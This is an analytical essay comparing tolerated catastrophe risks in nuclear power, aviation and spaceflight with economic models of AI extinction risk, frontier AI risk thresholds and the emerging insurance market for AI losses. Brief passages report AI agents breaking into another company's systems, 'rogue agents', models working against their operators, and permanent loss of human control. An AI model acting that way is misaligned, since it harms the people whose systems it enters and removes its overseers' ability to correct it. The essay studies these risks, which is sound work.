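Aviation regulators set much smaller probabilities, but for narrower events. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on aircraft systems, each failure that could destroy an airliner should have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from past accidents. Serious accidents had historically happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse,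 which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death is intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, it suggests a limit of 1 in 5,000 per year.

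NASA accepts a much higher risk for astronauts. Its contracts with Boeing and SpaceX required a chance of no more than 1 in 270 per mission that a crew member would die or be permanently disabled. This limit covers launch, a 210-day stay at the International Space Station and re-entry, according to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports that the figure for the space shuttle was 1 in 90 near the end of its service.

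| Activity | Limit or target | Who bears the risk? | Did they agree to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage | Mainly people living nearby | Not individually, though Congress gave regulators the authority to decide |
| Airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | Passengers, crew and people below | Passengers and crew agree in a loose sense, people below don't |
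| British workplace | 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker's death | Workers | Partly, by taking the job |
| British industrial site | 1 in 10,000 per year for a neighbour's death | People living nearby | No |
| Flight to the space station | 1 in 270 per mission | Astronauts | Yes |

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a single scale. But the people who face the highest risk in the table also had the most say in whether to take it. The first astronauts to fly on SpaceX's Crew Dragon told SpaceNews that they understood and accepted the risks of a new spacecraft. Nobody could get similar consent from everyone who might die in an AI catastrophe.

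### How reliable are the numbers?

Engineers can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened by combining the chances of smaller failures that have happened. Suppose a reactor's core will overheat only if a pump and its backup both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both pumps, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 900. As with insurance, overlooking a shared cause can make the estimate far too low.

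NASA's experience shows how much such a figure can depend on the assumptions. *NASA Commercial Crew Program*, a 2018 report by the US Congress's auditors (GAO), found that officials planned to apply three different limits to the same spacecraft. The programme's managers would use the contract figure of 1 in 270, the chief safety officer 1 in 200, and the agency's final certification 1 in 150. Officials also disagreed about which model of space debris to use and whether to count precautions such as inspecting the spacecraft in orbit. The same spacecraft could therefore pass or fail depending on which test officials applied.

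A few successful flights don't establish how likely the loss of a crew is. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, published in June 2026, counts 12 crewed Crew Dragon missions. If the true risk were 1 in 270 per mission, the chance of flying 12 missions without losing a crew would be 96 percent. At the shuttle's 1 in 90, it would still be 87 percent.

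The exercise was still useful, because both companies added shielding against debris to improve their figures. The programme's manager told GAO that the measure worked best as a design tool. An estimate can help engineers find the weakest part of a system even when it is too uncertain to prove the whole system safe.

The chance that someone will cause a disaster on purpose is harder to estimate. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. A similar omission would matter a good deal for AI, since some of the gravest fears are that people will use a model to make weapons or that a model will work against its operators.

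### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Even a good estimate of most outcomes may not be enough, because very unlikely outcomes can account for most of the expected loss. Weitzman (2009) gave an extreme version of this argument, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

Suppose a disaster reduces everyone's consumption to a fraction c of its present level, and the harm it does is proportional to 1/c². The harm then grows much faster than the loss of consumption, because people who have almost nothing suffer greatly from losing a little more.

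| Consumption falls to | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 |

Each further row adds another 1, so the expected harm is infinite. If the probabilities were instead 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million, 1 in a billion and so on, the rows would add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, for a total of only about 0.11. The expected harm therefore depends on how quickly the probabilities fall in a range where nobody has observations.

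Weitzman argued that ignorance produces these fat tails. Even if economic growth follows a bell curve, people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited record, so they should give extreme outcomes more weight than if they knew the width. He showed that, on common assumptions about risk aversion, no finite amount of data solves this problem. Society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to guarantee a little more consumption in the worst futures.

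Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under special assumptions: the tails must be very fat, people must be strongly averse to risk, and society must be unable to learn and act in time. People with such preferences would also pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance that an asteroid would wipe everyone out, but actual societies don't behave that way.

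A limit on the harm is enough to avoid the infinite result. In the table, the expected harm would be about 2 if no outcome could be worse than 10,000 units, and about 3 if the limit were 1 million units. Weitzman recognised that a limit would make the answer finite, but he stressed that the answer would then depend on which limit people chose.

Nordhaus convincingly answers the claim that society should pay an unlimited amount, and his reply allows for a tolerable probability of catastrophe. The reply is less reassuring about AI, because his point about learning in time applies only if people can still correct the system after they notice a problem. Those who fear a single decisive failure doubt that people could.

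### Can each catastrophe be judged separately?

A government normally approves a project if its benefits exceed its costs. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that this rule can go wrong when several projects are each large enough to change how rich society is.

A society facing two equally bad catastrophes might give up 40 percent of its consumption to prevent either one while the other remained. If preventing each costs 30 percent, preventing either one is worthwhile when judged separately. But on a common assumption about risk aversion (the γ = 2 case below), once society has prevented one catastrophe, it would pay only 28.6 percent of its remaining consumption to prevent the other. That is less than the 30 percent it costs, so society should prevent only one.

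The right amount to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe depends partly on what else society is trying to prevent. If AI could also help prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics, a limit based only on its dangers would leave out some of the lives it might save. Judging each risk separately is a reasonable shortcut when the risks are small and their remedies are cheap.

### Could faster growth justify a risk of extinction?

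In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) built two economic models to compare the benefits of AI with the chance that it kills everyone. In the first, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of ending the world. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors then consume the same amount forever.

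The decision depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones calls this ratio v. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and a year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, so v is about 6. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as:

δ × v < g

Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. If v, the value people place on their lives relative to further consumption, starts at 6, the expected yearly loss is 1 percent times 6, or 6 percent. This is less than the 10 percent growth, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the growth.

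How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit.

| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
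| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, δ × v is 12 percent, and people should never start, whichever value of γ they have. Jones says he made up both probabilities for illustration, yet doubling the yearly chance changes the result from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people first adopt AI. He assumes that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and works out the highest risk worth accepting. He also considers a "singularity", in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately, and the possibility that AI halves the death rate from other causes, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year.

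| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite consumption justifies only a limited risk when γ is 2, because wellbeing then has a ceiling. A year of life at today's American living standard is worth 6 units of wellbeing, and infinite consumption would raise that only to the ceiling of 7. If wellbeing would otherwise stay at 6 forever, people should accept a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth would bring them closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

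Longer lives change the result because this ceiling doesn't limit their value. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and people with a γ of 2 or 3 should accept a risk of more than one in four.

Whether AI reduces other deaths matters even more when later generations are given more weight. With infinite consumption and a γ of 3, the added weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 2.6 percent to 0.9 percent if AI doesn't reduce other deaths. If AI halves them, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from 27 percent to 91 percent, because later generations would live longer too. Someone who thinks the main duty to future people is to make sure they exist may reasonably reject that conclusion.

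Another reason to doubt the higher figures is that Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying. But only the second disaster would leave survivors who could rebuild. He acknowledges that many people would want to treat the two differently, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

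He also leaves out the option value of delaying AI until it is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, by Houlden, extends the model to include pauses for safety research and growth without AI, and finds a weaker case for taking large risks.

### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and considers how much to spend on making it safer. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head.

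The best budget also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main example, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This counts only people alive today. If Jones gives modest weight to future generations, the best spending rises to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

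Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

In a third of the simulations, however, the best budget was zero, because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little. The best budget would also be zero in the main example if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. In this model, as in Gordon and Loeb's model of computer security, it can be best to leave a danger alone because protection reduces it too little for the money. Jones assumes that even the first safety measures are expensive for what they achieve. If some cheap precautions worked well, they would be worth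 buying even at a risk of 0.1 percent.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without any unusual concern for the distant future. In both arguments, a death in a catastrophe counts the same as a death in a road accident, so they probably understate the loss if extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

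### What limits apply to AI now?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies adequately reduced them. Most of their published thresholds describe what a model can do. For example, a company might test whether its model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards if it could.

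*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies also decide how much risk would be too much, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies would use this limit to choose their capability thresholds, but would mostly rely on those thresholds in everyday decisions because they are easier to test. The NRC similarly uses core damage as a stand-in for deaths, which are harder to predict. But nuclear engineers can calculate roughly how often core damage would lead to a release of radiation, while AI companies have little evidence of how often a dangerous capability would lead to a catastrophe.

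The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies that sign its safety chapter to define measurable levels of each systemic risk they identify and to explain how they will judge whether the risk is acceptable. They must allow a safety margin, and they may continue developing or offering a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The levels must refer to the model's capabilities, but estimates of probability are optional. A company can therefore comply without stating what chance of catastrophe it accepts.

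California's SB 53 doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe either.

Few companies have volunteered such a figure. The 2025 evaluation of safety frameworks mentioned earlier found none that defined its risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. In December 2025, a former ExxonMobil engineer wrote in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* that he knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superhuman AI, and the engineer thinks extinction is very likely if people build it. But his complaint about missing estimates doesn't depend on that view, because a company that calls its remaining risk acceptable should be able to say roughly how large that risk is.

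He compares AI with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. Compton's colleagues could check the danger with known physics, and they found it negligible. AI developers have no comparable calculation, so a limit of 3 in a million would in practice forbid any project whose developers thought extinction was a real possibility.

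### Would the experts' estimates pass?

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events, gave a median of 0.38 percent.

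The institute later brought together people who disagreed strongly about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The gap narrowed little after months of forecasters' arguments and evidence. These studies covered somewhat different events and periods and are several years old, so the comparison below is only rough.

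The "acceptable" columns use Jones's second model with 10 percent growth. The last column uses his spending model and treats the whole risk as arriving at the end of the next decade. It keeps the other assumptions of his main example.

| Estimated chance | Acceptable if γ = 3? | Acceptable if γ = 2? | Acceptable if γ = 3 and AI halves other deaths? | Best safety budget, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
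| 0.12% (sceptical group) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5% |
| 3% (AI experts) | No | Yes | Yes | 27% |
| 5% (researchers, lower median) | No | No, just barely | Yes | 33% |
| 10% (researchers, higher median) | No | No | Yes | 40% |
| 20% (worried group) | No | No | Yes | 46% |

All of these estimates would be low enough to accept if AI could halve deaths from other causes, but all would fail Compton's test. People who disagree about whether to build AI may therefore agree about the probability of catastrophe but disagree about how much AI would improve health, or about whether anyone has the right to risk other people's lives. Better forecasts would help most in the cases between the columns' extremes, where the highest acceptable risk is a few percent.

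The budgets at the bottom of the table are so large that they cast doubt on the model's starting point. Jones's spending model doesn't include the option of delay, and few governments would spend 40 percent of GDP on making a technology safer if they could delay it for less.

The nuclear limits give a stricter comparison. If the sceptical group's 0.12 percent is spread evenly over 75 years, it comes to about 1 in 60,000 per year, some 16 times the NRC's proposed limit for a large release from one reactor. A hundred reactors at that limit would have a combined 1 in 10,000 chance of a large release each year, which is higher than the sceptics' figure for AI. However, a large release would kill at most a tiny fraction of the world's population.

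## Which AI losses will insurers carry today?

Insurers have to decide how to treat AI whenever a business renews its policies, whether or not experts agree about the danger. Most current business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, an arrangement known as silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, silent cover accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers covered cyberattacks the same way before NotPetya and charged nothing for the risk. Many are now excluding AI from their standard policies, and a few have begun to sell policies written for it.

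### The exclusions

More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their upcoming policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper cites an April report by the news outlet The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Neither figure measures how many businesses have lost cover, because insurers don't have to use the exclusions regulators approve. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use the one it filed. The approval rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often regulators approve other exclusions.

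The wording of AI exclusions varies widely. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published an exclusion for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add it to general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to outsiders. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company that used no AI could lose its cover because a claimant alleged that it had. In July 2026, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

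Other insurers cover AI losses but cap the payout. A company might have $10 million of cyber cover, of which only $500,000 applies to AI losses.

Older policy wording can leave some AI losses uncovered even without an exclusion. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a review that drew on about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not pay for losses caused by a rogue agent.

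Many businesses probably don't know whether their insurance covers AI losses. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 business customers in six countries in early 2025. More than 60 percent of the medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI. They may have been right at the time, but their cover could change at the next renewal. Over 90 percent of all the firms wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. The association considers this last result surprisingly high and treats it with caution.

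Insurers are reacting partly to lawsuits. The total number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures CSIS takes from Testudo, which sells AI insurance.

### The specialist policies

| Seller | On sale since | What the cover is for |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | An AI tool that performs worse than an agreed standard |
| Armilla | 2025 | Model errors, invented answers, poor performance and breaches of regulations |
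| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | 2025 | Failures of AI agents, including data leaks |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits against companies over their use of generative AI |
| CFC | June 2026 | AI risks, through explicit wording in seven of its existing lines of insurance |

These policies are small. Armilla covers each customer for up to $25 million, and AIUC covers each for up to $50 million. CSIS describes that range as the ceiling for the specialist market.

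Munich Re's policy comes closest to the way banks handle fraud. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate, and the policy pays if the tool exceeds it, without a lawsuit. Suppose a lender's tool reads 100,000 documents a year, and the policy pays $400 for each error beyond 2 percent of the documents. If the tool gets 3 percent wrong, it makes 1,000 errors beyond that limit, and the insurer owes $400,000. A customer like this produces thousands of errors a year, so the insurer can measure the loss rate closely, provided that someone checks the tool's answers.

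Sellers of liability policies have no such record to rely on, so they try to inspect the customer instead. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against a standard it wrote. Underwriters at Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, ask how a company governs its AI before offering cover.

Current AI coverage favours companies that build their own systems. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in October 2024, but this mainly covers companies that develop and run their own models and may not help those that use a service such as ChatGPT. An insurer can examine how a developer trained and tested its model, but a company that uses someone else's model usually can't provide that information.

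### What cover do the AI laboratories have?

OpenAI has insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that CSIS cites. The figure came from people familiar with the policy, so it is less certain than a published one, and the cover may have changed since. CSIS reports that Anthropic is using its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI's full reported cover would pay a fifth of a settlement that size, if the policy applied to copyright claims at all.

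Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, says the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for the companies that supply the leading models. Even in cyber insurance, a much older market, a large company can buy only around $750 million of cover.

The gap is narrower for ordinary users of AI. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used a deepfake of its executives. Armilla's $25 million limit would just cover that loss, if the policy included that type of fraud. A refund invented by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. Armilla's limit is ample for most mistakes by a single company's chatbot, and the shortage of cover mostly affects the largest buyers.

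OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers that a company owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can help the company set money aside and buy reinsurance, but the company still pays for its own losses unless the captive passes the risk on to someone else.

AI labs also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a shop paid $30,000 in that period and its AI agent then made a $2 million mistake, the shop could recover at most $30,000 from OpenAI. It would bear nearly all of the loss if its own insurer had excluded AI. The leading providers do protect customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, but not against claims of injury, defamation, discrimination or fraud.

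### A map of the market

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using what insurers had said publicly by May 2026. They found no public position for 969 of the 1,430 combinations. The other 461 divided as follows.

| Position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The product expressly covers the threat | 243 | 53% |
| The wording is silent or unclear | 127 | 28% |
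| The insurer excludes the threat | 91 | 20% |

The map is more encouraging than the count of filings, but it shows what insurers advertise, and their actual policies may cover less. Leung and colleagues treat their count of covered risks as an upper limit. They coded AIUC as covering 44 of the 55 threats and Munich Re's older product as covering only 12. However, a narrow policy with a clear test for payment may be worth more to a buyer than a broad one.

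Several insurers expressly cover invented answers, copyright claims, leaks of sensitive data and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes). Policies more often don't mention "shadow AI" (tools that employees use without permission) or attacks that run up a company's computing bill.

The best-covered AI threats aren't necessarily the ones causing the most trouble. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026 that found no cases of model drift. Yet seven insurance products covered drift, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may be underreported because a tool that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news.

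CSIS is more pessimistic, but it reads too much into a table in the Geneva Association's report. The table sets 14 AI risks against eight types of policy, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, which it describes as a picture of the insurers' retreat. However, the table draws on work that Aon published in 2023, before the recent exclusions, and "excluded" there means that a customer would have to buy an addition to the policy. Many of the gaps are also to be expected, since insurance against claims by employees, for example, would not normally cover a product recall, with or without AI.

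### Does AI meet the criteria for insurability?

The Geneva Association judged generative AI against Berliner's criteria, which it counts as nine because it lists public policy and legality separately. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the summary of that work, name three on which AI does worst:

- The maximum possible loss is too large. Faulty or malicious code from a model could disrupt many services at once.
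- The average loss is high and hard to estimate, because losses vary widely between uses and industries.
- Customers know much more than insurers about how they use AI, and the firms that have suffered severe failures are the keenest to buy cover.

CSIS reports that AI fails three criteria outright, but in one passage it lists the frequency of losses among them instead of their average size. The Geneva Association is more hopeful about frequency and expects enough losses to study in the medium term. CSIS also says in some places that five criteria are under lesser strain, and in another that six are. The association describes some difficulty under all nine criteria, so the number depends on whether the mildest difficulty is counted. The association calls its ratings subjective and open to debate.

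Leung and colleagues reach a different conclusion about invented answers, which they rate as meeting all six of their own criteria. The two assessments are compatible because the Geneva Association rated generative AI as a whole, from medical advice to fraud, while Leung and colleagues rated one type of failure at a time. An insurer would have the same trouble setting a single price for AI as it would for "accidents".

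To illustrate how widely AI losses vary, CSIS's paper lists the Air Canada refund, the Arup fraud, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes them all to systems that confidently produce false content. Their average, about $400 million, is far from any of them. But the deepfake in the Arup case did what the criminals intended, and Anthropic settled a copyright claim. An insurer would price these as separate risks, and losses would probably vary much less within each.

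The Geneva Association's assessment also leaves out harm to society at large, so its poor rating for maximum possible loss reflects damage to businesses and their customers, not human extinction.

### From one model fault to thousands of claims

Pricing each type of failure separately doesn't help insurers if one fault affects many customers at once. Three companies supply the models behind most business AI, so policyholders in unrelated industries may depend on the same supplier. Kalinich says insurers can't afford a single mistake by a provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

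Suppose 50,000 companies use agents to pay their invoices. They bought the agents from 40 software firms, all of which rent the same model. The provider releases an update that makes the model misread amounts written in the German style, so that it takes 4.500,00 (four thousand five hundred) for 450,000. The claims could then build up like this:

1. Over two days, before the provider withdraws the update, agents at 4,000 companies overpay their suppliers. The companies recover most of the money but lose an average of $100,000 each, or $400 million in total.
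2. The companies claim on their own policies. Some cyber insurers refuse because nobody broke in, and some crime insurers refuse because nobody stole anything. Companies with AI policies have a better chance of payment.
3. Companies that are still out of pocket sue the software firms, which claim on their professional liability insurance.
4. The software firms turn to the model provider, whose contracts cap its liability at a year's fees. If each firm had paid $1 million, they could recover at most $40 million between them, leaving $360 million for insurers and their customers.
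5. Insurers pass part of their losses to reinsurers, which receive claims from many insurers, and under several types of policy, for what was a single mistake.

If each company had an independent 1 percent chance of such a loss each year, insurers would expect about 500 claims a year, and the number would nearly always fall between 430 and 570. In this case, they receive about eight years' worth of claims in two days.

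The industry could pay $400 million, far less than the roughly $3 billion it covered after NotPetya. If the fault went unnoticed for longer and cost 20,000 companies $2.5 million each, the total would be $50 billion, well above the low tens of billions that Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear under strain. An insurer would have trouble telling beforehand from its policies which of these events it was exposed to. It may not know which model each customer uses, and it has no measure, like wind speed for a storm, that indicates how bad a model fault will be.

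Companies that use the same model won't necessarily all suffer the same loss. In the example, 46,000 companies avoid it because they had no German-style invoices that week, capped what an agent could pay, or had a person approve large sums. Companies can also keep a second model ready. CSIS argues that shared losses are a worse problem for AI than for cyber because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. This contrast seems overstated, since CSIS itself compares a model fault with the CrowdStrike outage, in which one piece of shared software disrupted companies around the world.

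Leung and colleagues found no product that would protect insurers against claims piling up in this way. Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover far more AI risk, but they advise them to exclude losses caused by failures at a model provider for now. The 4,000 companies would then bear the loss themselves. The exclusion would be hard to enforce without detailed records, because the insurer would have to show that the provider's model, not the company's own instructions, had caused the overpayment.

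### Which AI harms resemble fraud?

The table shows whether each of six AI harms meets the six conditions that make card fraud tolerable. The entries are judgments, and several depend on how companies use AI.

| Harm | Many losses? | Roughly independent? | Bounded? | Measurable from past data? | Can money repay it? | Do payer and victim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot promises a wrong refund | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Soon, if companies keep records | Yes | Yes |
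| An agent makes a mistaken payment | Probably | Mostly, apart from shared faults | Yes, if the company caps payments | Not yet | Yes | Usually |
| An AI tool leaks personal data | Yes | Partly | For the insurer, through policy limits | Partly, from cyber claims | Partly | Usually |
| One fault strikes many firms | No | No | Only loosely | No | Yes, if someone has the money | Some firms and insurers may not |
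| An attacker uses AI to kill many people | No | No | No | No | Not for the dead | Many victims don't, and insurers may not |
| People permanently lose control of AI | No | No | No | No | No | Perhaps neither |

Wrong refunds and mistaken payments resemble card fraud. A company could work out its loss rate, compare it with the cost of having staff check every message or payment, and accept the remaining losses. The main difficulty is that the record of such losses is still short. Mistaken payments stop resembling fraud when an agent can spend without a limit, because a single error could then cost more than the company had saved by using agents.

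For the company, a data leak resembles fraud, and insurance pays to notify the victims and settle their claims. But the victims remain exposed if the leak includes information like medical records, which can't be made secret again the way a stolen card number can be cancelled.

Losses from a fault shared by many firms don't meet the conditions that make losses predictable. Money could still repair the damage, but finding enough of it would be difficult. Companies could tolerate small shared faults as they tolerate cloud outages, but a low loss rate in ordinary years would be a poor guide to the size of the worst loss.

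A mass-casualty attack also involves a person who chooses when to strike and tries to do as much harm as possible. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, and they don't think insurance can replace law enforcement. Compensation could still help survivors and the families of the dead, as it does after terrorism.

Permanent loss of human control has almost nothing in common with fraud. Even if people and insurers survived, a payment would not restore people's power to correct the system or decide their own future.

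### Which refusals could time cure?

An exclusion doesn't prove that a risk is uninsurable. Insurers removed cyber losses from their general policies before they built a separate market for them, and a lawyer quoted by CSIS, who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, says they are following the same plan with AI. In Leung and colleagues' map, some insurers already cover many of the threats that others exclude.

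One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether an insurer would sell the cover if it knew the exact probability and cost of the loss. An insurer almost certainly would cover a chatbot's wrong refunds on those terms, so a refusal today reflects missing data. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in its market found that most answers about AI rested on opinion because insurers collect little information about how customers use it. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, yet in a separate survey only one in five businesses reported mature controls over autonomous agents.

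Insurers may not get the data they need just by waiting. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and AI changes faster. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims would come from agents doing much shorter and probably less consequential work. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers rely more on repeatedly testing the systems they cover. They also believe a single company could get billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates, though the lead author's employer would benefit from that growth. Testing also requires access, and CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers can't properly evaluate models such as Mythos while their developers restrict who may use them.

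Knowing the exact risk of a fault that strikes thousands of firms would help an insurer set a price and decide how many customers to accept. But the insurer would still need enough capital to pay them all at once, and customers might refuse to pay what that capital costs. Better data can't make the losses independent, though companies could make them less correlated by spreading their business among more models.

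Insurance against permanently losing control of AI would not be useful even if insurers knew the exact probability, because no payment could restore what people had lost.

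## Will smaller AI failures give warning before an irreversible one?

Banks can tolerate fraud partly because they learn from it. A stolen card number soon leads to a disputed payment, the bank looks for the pattern, and the next thief to try the same trick is more likely to fail. With millions of cases a year, a bank can change a fraud check and see within months whether losses fall. If people can learn from small AI failures in the same way, those failures could help them avoid large ones that insurance can't repair.

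### The case for repeated, correctable failures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. A new AI method changes little until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because they had to redesign their factories before they could benefit.

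"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. It cites a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as whether someone will commit a crime, which found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of road tests had to be safe enough to justify a larger one. People can also respond after a mistake, as they did with new curbs on trading after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

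Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures to stop superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

The evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" that people are adopting AI slowly is becoming dated. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's index suggests that AI use has since grown much faster than factories' use of electricity did. "AI as Normal Technology" also says that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. But the most serious agent incidents of 2026 happened while developers were training and testing models, before customers had adopted them.

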